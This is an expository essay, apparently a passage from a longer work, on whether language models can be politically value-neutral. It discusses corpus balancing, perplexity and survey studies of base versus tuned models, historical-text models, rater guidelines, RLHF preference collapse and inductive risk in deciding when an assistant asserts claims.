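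An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025), compared eight models' answers on 32 US Supreme Court cases with a public survey and with documents from five corpora. Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus. Most of the models had no significant correlation with the survey respondents, either overall or with Democrats and Republicans separately. But GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched Dolma better than it matched the respondents, so here too, resemblance to a corpus does not show that a model learned its opinions from it.

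A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the political mix of the text. The change would very likely have some effect, since a base model learns only from its training text. But a developer cannot determine from a correlation how large the effect would be, or how much of it would remain after raters and written principles had shaped the assistant.

### Balancing the corpus

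A developer who wants to balance training text that leans left must first decide what should be equal. Suppose a corpus has 900 articles about raising the minimum wage: 600 in favour, written by 100 authors, and 300 against, written by 150 other authors. In a poll, 60% of the public supports a rise. The articles in favour would get 50% of the weight if the two sides counted equally, 40% if each author counted equally, and 60% if the text matched the poll.

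| Rule | Articles in favour | Articles against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Same number for each side | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| One article per author | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Match the poll | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Keep only articles that cite wage data | 210 | 90 | 70% |

Each selection rule treats something equally. Including equal numbers of articles gives both positions the same space, but the shares change if the developer counts abolishing the minimum wage as a third position. Giving each author equal weight stops a few prolific writers from dominating, though it ignores everyone who never publishes. Matching the text to a poll includes those people, but the developer has to choose between the population of one country and the world's, and a popular view may still be mistaken. Selecting for evidence favours better-supported claims, but a rule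 that requires wage data would again leave out the objection based on freedom of contract.

The correct rule depends on whether fairness is owed to positions, writers, citizens or the truth. People disagree about that for moral and political reasons, and no fact about the 900 articles settles it. A developer therefore makes a value judgement whether they balance the corpus or leave it alone.

A corpus with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents could still be very one-sided on individual issues, such as housing or guns. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity.

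Ceron and colleagues argue that giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean making room for defences of Nazism, and they ask developers to document what their data contains instead. Outsiders could then see which selection rule the developer chose and object to it. Documentation also exposes mistakes that people on every side would want to correct, such as a filter for obscene words that deletes medical pages.

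## Using the pretrained model as a neutral baseline

Because raters and written principles bring values into an assistant, one might propose leaving out both and using the base model. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the next token, and this objective includes no political party or moral view. On this view, a base model reflects what people wrote, and values enter only when a company modifies the model.

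The proposal has some merit. Pretraining applies the same rule to sentences for and against a higher minimum wage, and nobody at the company has to say which are better. Post-training gives a few people a lot of influence over the answers. Developers choose and filter the corpus, so a base model can reflect only the text they kept. But defenders of the proposal can accept this and still claim that pretraining adds no bias of its own.

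### How well models predict each party's texts

One way to test the claim is to give a model texts by different parties and see how well it predicts them. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens, the formula is:

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

Here P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and its base-2 logarithm is −8. Dividing by the number of tokens and changing the sign gives 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model did as well as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means a better prediction.

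Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, call a model fair if it predicts every party's texts equally well. They tested five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, along with the instruction-tuned version of each, which its developer trained further to follow requests. The texts were party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether. Longer texts are easier to predict, so they matched the manifestos and national debates for length across parties. For the manifestos, they also measured prediction per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

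One study used manifestos from the same five families of parties in ten languages. For each language, it ranked the families by how well the model predicted their manifestos, from 4 points for the best-predicted family to 0 for the worst, and then averaged each family's points across the languages. A fair model would give every family an average of 2.0.

| Party family | Five base models | Five tuned models |
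|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 2.6 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The base models clearly fail this test, although they do not favour the left in general. They predicted conservative manifestos better than liberal ones or those of parties to the left of the social democrats. Results for the European Parliament speeches were similar. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 21.7 for members with no group.

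Party size does not fully explain the differences. The same model had a perplexity of only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group. Among Portuguese party manifestos, it predicted a small animal-rights party's slightly better than the Socialists', and the far-right party Chega's worst.

Instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern. Across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base and tuned models correlated at 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political fairness in language models comes from pretraining.

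Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a low perplexity does not mean that the model is biased towards the text's views. Stock phrases are easy to predict whatever their politics, and a party's texts may be hard to predict because they cover unusual subjects or use an unusual style. Lerner and Yvon could not trace the causes because they had no access to the models' training data.

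Even so, their test exposes a problem for the mirror proposal. Suppose nationalist manifestos are rarer in the corpus than social democratic ones, or more varied in their wording. A model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would still predict the nationalist manifestos less well, so it would fail the fairness test because it was an accurate mirror. A model can reflect the text accurately and treat the parties equally only if every party's text happens to be equally predictable.

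This inequality affects translation. When a base model predicted a European group's speeches poorly, its tuned version tended to translate them poorly too. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, depending on the model and the scoring method for translations. A member without a group could therefore get a worse translation than a social democrat, though nobody at the company intended it.

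### Survey answers before and after tuning

A second comparison seems to contradict the first. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put policy questions from a large survey of American voters to base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept the most common answer. They placed the models on a scale derived from the voters' answers, with Democrats at the negative end.

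On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scored −3.06. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored within about a point of voters who leaned towards neither party, while base Llama scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. The tuned versions of all three scored around −2.75, a shift towards the Democrats of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points in the same direction. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it.

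The base models' scores near the centre may not support the mirror proposal, because such scores can arise in several ways. The models were asked to answer "Support" or "Oppose", so a model scores near the centre by giving a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. The base models gave a near-even mix, and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Tossing a coin would give a similar result. The three models' answers were less random than that, since their most frequent answers mostly stayed the same when the options swapped places. But a model that supported almost every proposal would also pass that check, and could score near the centre if the survey contained enough proposals from each side.

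A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, failed the check completely. It answered every question with whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", so the researchers excluded it. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), cited by Lerner and Yvon, also found that surveys could not measure base models' bias because the models' answers varied too much with the phrasing of the question.

Llama 3.1 70B appears in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole conflict. Tuning moved it one point towards the Democrats on the 2022 survey questions. In the manifesto ranking, tuning lowered its score for social democrats from 3.3 to 3.1 and raised its score for nationalists from 0.4 to 0.6, a small shift towards the nationalists.

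Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are ordinary grammar and vocabulary that have little to do with opinions. A survey answer, however, depends on one word. Suppose a base model gives "Support" a probability of 48% on some proposal, and tuning raises this to 52%. The most frequent answer may well switch to "Support", while the perplexity of a manifesto barely changes. Tuning can therefore change a model's stated opinions with little effect on how well it predicts different parties' writing.

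Each conclusion is sound within limits, but neither shows that a base model is neutral. Lerner and Yvon's conclusion applies to tasks such as translation, where a model processes what politicians said. Aldahoul and colleagues' conclusion applies to the opinions a model gives when asked, though it rests on only three pairs of models. The direction of their result fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a wider margin in OLMo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data.

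### Which answer is the mirror?

Suppose a base model has learned its corpus perfectly, and 64% of the relevant text favours raising the minimum wage while 36% opposes it. If users ask for a one-word answer on whether to raise it, someone still has to set the temperature, the sampling setting that raises or lowers the chance of getting the more likely answer.

At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Yes" 64% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the two answers' probabilities, giving 0.4096 and 0.1296, so the share of "Yes" rises to 0.4096 / 0.5392, or about 76%. If the operator always takes the most likely answer, every user gets "Yes". At a temperature of 2, the share of "Yes" falls to 57%.

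The first setting reflects the text most closely, because it reproduces the proportions of answers in it. But each user sees only a "Yes" or a "No" and doesn't learn that the writers disagreed. Always choosing the most likely answer gives everyone the same reply, but it removes the minority view altogether. An operator who wants users to see the disagreement would have the assistant describe it, which a base model does not reliably do when asked.

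The 64% also depends on which text counts as relevant, and for a base model that depends on the wording of the prompt. The same question might get one answer after the opening of a trade union newsletter and another after the opening of a business column. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that language models in general have answer patterns that vary with the role and instructions they get, with no single ideology underneath. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences which of many groups of writers a base model reflects.

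### What a base model did with other people's values

A neutral model should at least preserve the values of a text it summarises. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2021 test of this on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had undergone very little tuning. The researchers had it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical writing from several countries, then compared the values in the summaries with those in the originals.

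One text came from an Australian firearms law that makes owning a gun a privilege conditional on public safety. Four of the six summaries conveyed this reasonably well. One reversed it, warning of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and told readers to ask their representatives to vote against the bill.

Outputs for other texts were less faithful. In a passage from *The Second Sex*, the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who want a woman to resist just enough to make her submission flattering. Only three of nine summaries kept the criticism, and one turned it into advice that women find nice men boring. Six of twenty outputs were faithful to a speech by the German chancellor Angela Merkel about Germany's duties to refugees. Only one of twelve presented *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism, as a source of unity and freedom, as the French government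 had.

The model did much better with documents that many countries had negotiated. Seven of eight summaries of a United Nations text on women's rights preserved its values. Johnson and colleagues suggest that joint authorship may have made the values harder to distort, or that wording chosen to be acceptable across many cultures gave the model less to reinterpret.

The researchers chose texts that they expected to conflict with common American values, and judged the results by discussing them among themselves. They present the examples as illustrations, not as estimates of how often such changes happen. Some failures may reflect a weak model. American values are a more convincing explanation for the gun law example than for the secularism one, since French politicians also connect secularism with fears about Islam.

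Still, the gun-law summary shows how a base model can reflect its corpus and misrepresent the text it is given. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data, much of it American. On an American web page, a passage about gun control may well be followed by an appeal to contact a representative. Such an appeal could be a good prediction of what people write, but it is a bad summary of Australian law. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which could have strengthened such tendencies. At that setting, a 64% lean in the minimum-wage example would become about 87%.

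### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models only on text written before a chosen date. These models are trained by the same rule as a modern base model, so they show what that rule produces when the people who wrote the training text held different values.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Two of them, given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock character of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented its statistics, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with a figure of 82,000 for the whole province. Given an ordinary opening for a Warsaw news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

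The first prompt named the subject, so the experiment shows that the model can produce such writing but not how often it would. The researchers treat the result as evidence that the model learned the writing of its period "without sanitising it", and argue that suppressing the prejudice would make the model less useful to historians. That is a good reason to keep the prejudice in a research tool, but not to call the model neutral about Jews.

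Talkie, another of these models, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to predict whether an AI model would judge morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Some predicted Talkie's judgments and others predicted those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own, and this belief weakened more in the Talkie group. Talkie's judgments presumably differed from what they expected of the past.

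Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to a model trained on historical texts does not establish what people of the time believed. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, speak of giving the past a voice, but only some people of the past got into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters a commentator explored in the model Talkie included a physician, a journalist and a gentleman, and notes how much women's voices are missing. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that training may flatten the differences among the people who did write.

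TypewriterLM, a language model with a cut-off of 1913, is an extreme case. About 98% of its training text came from books in Harvard's library collections (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). A model like this could at best reflect what authors, publishers and librarians thought worth keeping.

The same researchers provide some support for the mirror proposal, because they had to work hard to keep modern values out after pretraining. Example answers from living people or current models would have brought in modern perspectives, so Luo and colleagues built every example answer from a historical passage, using only its words and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They still used a modern model to write some of the questions, but people checked those for signs of later knowledge.

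Post-training can add values, but the pretrained model already has some. The claim that a model only mirrors what people wrote is as true of the Polish models as of a base model trained on this year's web, yet few readers today would accept it as proof that the Polish models are neutral. A newspaper reader in Galicia in 1900 might have found nothing unusual in their output, because he shared the values in it. Readers today may overlook the values in a modern base model for the same reason.

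### Why prediction picks up prejudice

Some critics think that better text would not solve this. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows from the way these models learn meaning. He compares three statements about nurses in present-day America:

1. A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker.
2. A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work.
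3. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two are true only because of how society happens to be. Using the second to guess who works as a nurse is harmless. But many people would find it unfair to use the third by assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported it.

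A language model learns all three in the same way, from the words that tend to appear near "nurse". Its training rewards it for matching those patterns, without distinguishing a definition from a harmless fact or an unfair basis for judging people. On Resnik's account, a model that picks up the prejudices in its training text is therefore doing what its designers trained it to do.

He does not think human feedback removes the problem. It replaces biases from the writing of a huge number of people with biases from the judgements of far fewer. The usual method also penalises the tuned model for moving too far from the original, because otherwise it may lose useful abilities or start to write gibberish that scores well. The developer has to try to reduce the model's prejudices without damaging the knowledge it learned alongside them.

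One objection is that people write about unfair assumptions as well as making them. A large corpus contains many complaints from women whom strangers took for nurses, so a model could learn that the assumption is unfair. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction, but denies that this shows what guides its other outputs. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models could describe African Americans in positive terms while still showing prejudice against their dialect. He admits he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction, and limits his conclusion to general-purpose models trained on huge, unsystematic collections of text.

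Resnik's argument applies most strongly to the untuned base model. Even if the model has learned that many people consider an assumption unfair, its training does not teach it to avoid the assumption where the text makes it likely. But neither removing such a bias nor keeping it is value neutral. A developer who removes it as harmful is applying a value, because calling a bias harmful requires a standard of harm, as Resnik says. Leaving it in place favours the outlook of people who see nothing wrong with it.

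### The base model as a reference point

The base model is more useful as a fixed point from which to measure change. It does not have to be neutral for this purpose, just as geographers measure mountains from sea level without thinking that sea level is the correct height for land. Johnson and colleagues defend their study of GPT-3 partly on these grounds, arguing that records of a model's behaviour before tuning help later researchers judge whether tuning reduced a bias or merely hid it.

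The comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues depends on using the base model as a reference point. A tuned model's score of −2.75 gives its position relative to voters, but measuring how far post-training moved it requires the base model's score. A company cannot blame a shift of 3.4 points on the internet if the base model had already learned from the internet before the shift, so the comparison is useful to anyone who wants to hold the company responsible for its own choices.

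Such measurements need a base model that stays available and a test that works on both versions, and neither is guaranteed. OpenAI kept changing GPT-3 while Johnson and colleagues were testing it, and the original no longer exists. Companies often keep the base models behind their leading assistants private, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. If a base model's survey answers are unstable, they are also an unreliable starting point. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the wording and order of their questions and by also measuring perplexity.

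Distance from the base model also doesn't measure whether a change was an improvement. Suppose the base model answers "Yes" to a higher minimum wage 64% of the time, while one tuned version does so 50% of the time and another 78%. Both tuned versions have moved 14 points. A developer who wants an even split will prefer the first, and one who wants answers to match a poll in which 78% of the public supports a rise will prefer the second.

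## Training the model to behave as an assistant

Post-training can change the values a base model has learned from its corpus, but every method relies on somebody's judgement of what a good answer looks like.

### Writers, raters and guides

The people who write example answers make the first of these judgements. A writer answering the minimum-wage question could begin with the earnings of low-paid workers or with the jobs that firms might cut, and the model learns to imitate that choice. In OLMo 3's example answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one.

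Raters then compare answers, usually following a company's guide. Companies rarely publish these guides, but reporters have seen some. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes documents in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to a Politico report summarised by MobileSyrup (2025), an earlier version of Apple's guide classed intolerance as harmful and linked it to "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". In a 2025 version, Apple reportedly asked for more care with controversial subjects, including diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. Apple denied the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

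If an answer praises an employer's diversity programme, a rater using the earlier Apple guide might raise its score while one using xAI's might lower it, and both would be following their instructions correctly. An instruction that names only one side's faults isn't neutral even in procedure, because it gives raters no equivalent rule for the other side.

Written principles also leave much undecided, including how to weigh them when they conflict. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its assistant Claude into 329 items that a model could score, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. About 60% of the items concerned avoiding harm or being helpful. But a list of items does not determine how much weight to give harm avoidance when it conflicts with helpfulness, so the paper had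 to estimate those weights separately, from models' rankings of sample answers.

### Which harms count

Almost everyone wants an assistant to be helpful and harmless, but people disagree about what those words mean in practice. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet calling for the abolition of the minimum wage. One rater thinks the leaflet could harm low-paid workers. Another thinks that refusing would harm people whom the minimum wage keeps out of work, and a third objects to any limit on political speech. Each rater has to decide which of these harms count, and how much, before picking the harmless answer.

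*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. They disagreed more about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. They tended to give higher ratings to requests involving crime or danger to children, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm.

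Liberal, male and more educated raters tended to give lower ratings, while people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. But these and other rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the features of the requests. Hiring a politically balanced group of raters would therefore probably not change the average rating much.

Deciding which raters to trust may matter more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters, which looks like routine quality control, raised the average harm rating in the same data. With the small groups of raters typical in training, it also reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. Politics and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for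 it when hiring.

### How training magnifies a majority

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the assistant's answers. Suppose answer A begins with the earnings of the low-paid, answer B begins with the jobs that firms might cut, and 60% of raters prefer A. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that accounts for these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

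P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds of preferring A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Under the formula, those odds equal e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the scores differ by ln 1.5, about 0.41.

The developer then trains the assistant to maximise:

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty β (beta) sets the cost of moving. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), which for two answers gives:

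odds of A = original odds of A × 1.5^(1/β)

If the original model was equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the assistant's odds of giving A rather than B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1. It therefore gives A about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With equal starting odds, other settings give these shares of answer A:

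| Penalty β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |

This is equivalent to sampling from the raters' votes at a temperature of β, so only a penalty of β = 1 reproduces their actual split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model disregards the minority's preference altogether.

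The result also depends on how often the base model gave each answer. If it gave A 1% of the time, the same 60% majority and a penalty of 0.1 would raise that to just 37%. The penalty therefore preserves some of the base model's habits, including any that the raters dislike.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that A and B are the only possible answers, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Developers may stop earlier, so a real assistant may fall short of 98%. Experiments support the direction of the effect. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferences for answers that expressed fairness and also instructed them to express it. Fairness appeared in 82% of answers at a penalty of 0.01, 47% at 0.1 and 39% at 0.9.

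Whether this magnification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 40% who chose B had misread the answers, it would be reasonable to follow the majority. If they cared more about jobs than about pay, training would nearly eliminate from the model's answers a view that many people hold. The votes look the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which disagreements are mistakes.

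Slocum and colleagues propose a method with separate settings for variety and for closeness to the original model. In theory, one choice of settings could make the model match the raters' split, but they found that a compromise between that choice and the usual one worked best, because too much variety reduced quality. Xiao and colleagues tested another correction on two small models and reduced their mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29% and 41%. Even a perfect match would reproduce only the views of the raters the company had hired.

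### Narrower values than the public's

In a 2023 study of whose opinions language models reflect, Santurkar and co-authors found that models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion, according to Xiao and colleagues. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, though other causes could also produce it. The later survey comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues found that tuning had moved three models towards the Democrats.

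In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond party politics by comparing the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored both models and people on ten scales devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition and achievement. The leading proprietary models they list were on average 0.98 units from the human average, against a human benchmark of 0.53. Most of these models came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only about 10% of the people surveyed were of this type.

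They also conclude that models' values are more tightly clustered than those of any national population, but their figures support this for only 11 of the 21 models they highlight. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a country's spread comes from many people and a model's comes from one system answering repeatedly. One person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a country does. The comparison is still relevant for an assistant that answers millions of people.

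Tuning seems to be part of the cause. In three pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version's values were more tightly clustered and had a different centre. Tuning moved the values of Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but it moved those of early Llama models in a considerably different direction. A developer's choices therefore affect where a model's values end up, even if tuning tends to cluster those values more tightly.

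### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff thinks that one direction is unavoidable. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Judging harmlessness requires a moral standard, and developers use one based mainly on avoiding harm and treating people fairly.
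3. Liberals give priority to these concerns, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity.
4. An honest assistant follows the best evidence, which contradicts some claims that are more common on the far right, such as denials of climate change.
5. Therefore a harmless and honest assistant must lean left, and researchers who treat this as a defect are arguing against making models safe.

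He is right that harmlessness requires a moral standard, as the leaflet example shows. But the standard he describes is the one companies currently use. He notes that leading models have no instructions to honour authority or tradition. A company could write such instructions, so their absence does not show that a harmless model must lean left.

Conservatives have their own ideas of harm. A parent who values authority may think an assistant does harm by helping a 13-year-old deceive her family. A religious believer may say the same of a joke about a sacrament, and an opponent of abortion thinks that abortion kills a child. Raters could apply any of these standards as strictly as they apply a rule against hate speech. In the study by Li and colleagues, liberal raters tended to see less harm. The difference was small and the sample had only 100 people, but the result is hard to reconcile with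 the idea that only the left is cautious about harm.

Hagendorff adds that left-leaning governments tend to have lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. These are correlations, and choosing which outcomes to compare involves values. Someone who thinks a strong army prevents wars would not count lower military spending as a reduction in harm.

The premise about honesty is stronger, and he cites research in which training models to be more truthful increased their left-leaning bias. But the premise applies only to claims that evidence can settle. Evidence about the effects of minimum wages, for example, can't settle how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

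Gaebler and colleagues tested something close to his conclusion on three open models. They increased the reward for conservative argument, reduced the reward for liberal argument by the same amount, and left all other weights unchanged. They then trained each model on the highest-scoring answers. All three models moved to the right, including on political topics left out of training. Across their experiments, the range of change was comparable to the differences between existing models, and sometimes larger. Changing a model's political lean had little effect on its harmfulness, although the two were not completely independent.

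Another model judged the political lean of the answers, so the measurements depend partly on that judge, but the result suggests that a developer can move a model to the right without making it much more willing to cause harm. If Hagendorff replied that conservative answers are themselves harmful because they give weight to views that exclude people, the conclusion would become true by definition, since "harmless" would then mean harmless by a progressive standard.

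### Training one value changes others

A developer who shifts a model's politics on one subject may also shift them on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, but leaned either left or right. The model shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on the examples shifted the model further than showing it the same examples in a prompt. Some of the trained model's answers endorsed political violence or links between race and IQ.

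These extreme answers complicate the finding that political lean and harmfulness are largely separate. The results may differ because Gaebler and colleagues kept rewarding their models for avoiding harm while changing their politics, whereas training on narrow examples includes no such reward. A developer trying to correct a slant would have good reason to check the model's other behavior as well.

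However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changed models' scores on this popular political quiz regardless of what the training text was about. This effect cannot easily explain the results of Graham and colleagues, because left-leaning and right-leaning examples moved the same model in opposite directions.

The side effects extend beyond politics. Arora and colleagues studied 15 values in eight versions of open models. For each value, they selected pairs of answers in which only one expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that one. Models trained for justice also expressed more fairness, and models trained for creativity expressed more innovation. Training for honesty or empathy made models refuse more harmful requests, but models trained for creativity refused fewer of them than models trained for deception or violence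 did.

The models became more validating towards users whichever of the 15 values they were trained to express. They had also received a written instruction to express the value, so training may not be the only cause. In one tuned model, training alone raised the average share of answers expressing the chosen value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the instruction alone raised it to 42.9%. Whatever the cause, an assistant made open-minded in order to be neutral may also become more validating. It may then tell both supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage that they have a good point, and leave out the objections that each of them needs to hear.

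## Deciding how much evidence a claim needs before the model asserts it

Values also influence which factual claims an assistant makes. Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so somebody has to decide how probable a claim must be before the assistant states it as fact.

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal sleeping remedy can damage the liver. A few people have fallen ill after taking it, one small study found a link, and another found nothing. Together, this evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that the remedy damages the liver. An assistant could say that it does, say that it may, state the probability, or say "I don't know". The assistant would be value neutral here only if the evidence alone determined which of these responses it gave.

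### The value-free ideal and Rudner's objection

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for decades. According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in deciding which scientific claims to accept, though scientists may use their values to choose what to study or to rule out cruel experiments. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives two reasons for this view. First, elected institutions should set a democracy's goals, and they can't do this properly if experts' own goals have already influenced the findings they receive. Second, people lose some control over their lives if the findings they rely on contain other people's moral assumptions. Both reasons also apply to an assistant that advises millions of people.

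Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot meet this standard. Earlier critics had pointed out that scientists choose their problems partly for moral reasons and bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Rudner thought these arguments too weak, because a defender of the standard can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it.

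Rudner's argument starts from the fact that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since no evidence ever completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they need less assurance that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

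The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How much of that risk is acceptable depends on how bad each error would be. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) follows Hempel in holding that values are never evidence for a claim. Because poisoning is so harmful, people should demand more evidence before they call a drug safe, but the harm doesn't make the drug any more likely to contain poison.

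### A rule for when to assert

Standard decision theory makes Rudner's point exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c1 the cost of asserting it if it is false, and c2 the cost of withholding it if it is true. Correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of asserting the claim is then (1 − p) × c1, and the expected cost of withholding it is p × c2. Asserting is the better choice when:

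p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1

which rearranges to:

p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

The right-hand side is the threshold. For the warning about the sleeping remedy, with p = 0.6, different costs give these results:

| Cost of a false warning (c1) | Cost of a missing warning (c2) | Threshold | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Silence |
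| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Warning |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Warning |

Someone who has watched health scares ruin small producers and frighten people away from harmless remedies might choose the numbers in the first row, while a doctor who has treated liver failure might choose those in the last. They can agree about every study and about the figure of 0.6 and still want the assistant to do opposite things. Weighting the two errors equally does not avoid the disagreement, because it treats needless alarm as exactly as bad as an avoidable liver injury.

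How bad an error would be makes no practical difference to whether the assistant should assert a well-established fact. If a claim has a probability of 0.9999, the assistant should assert it unless asserting it if false would be at least 9,999 times as bad as withholding it if true. Inductive risk therefore gives no reason to hesitate before stating the boiling point of water. It matters for claims that are probable but unsettled, which include much of what people ask about health, diet and the economy.

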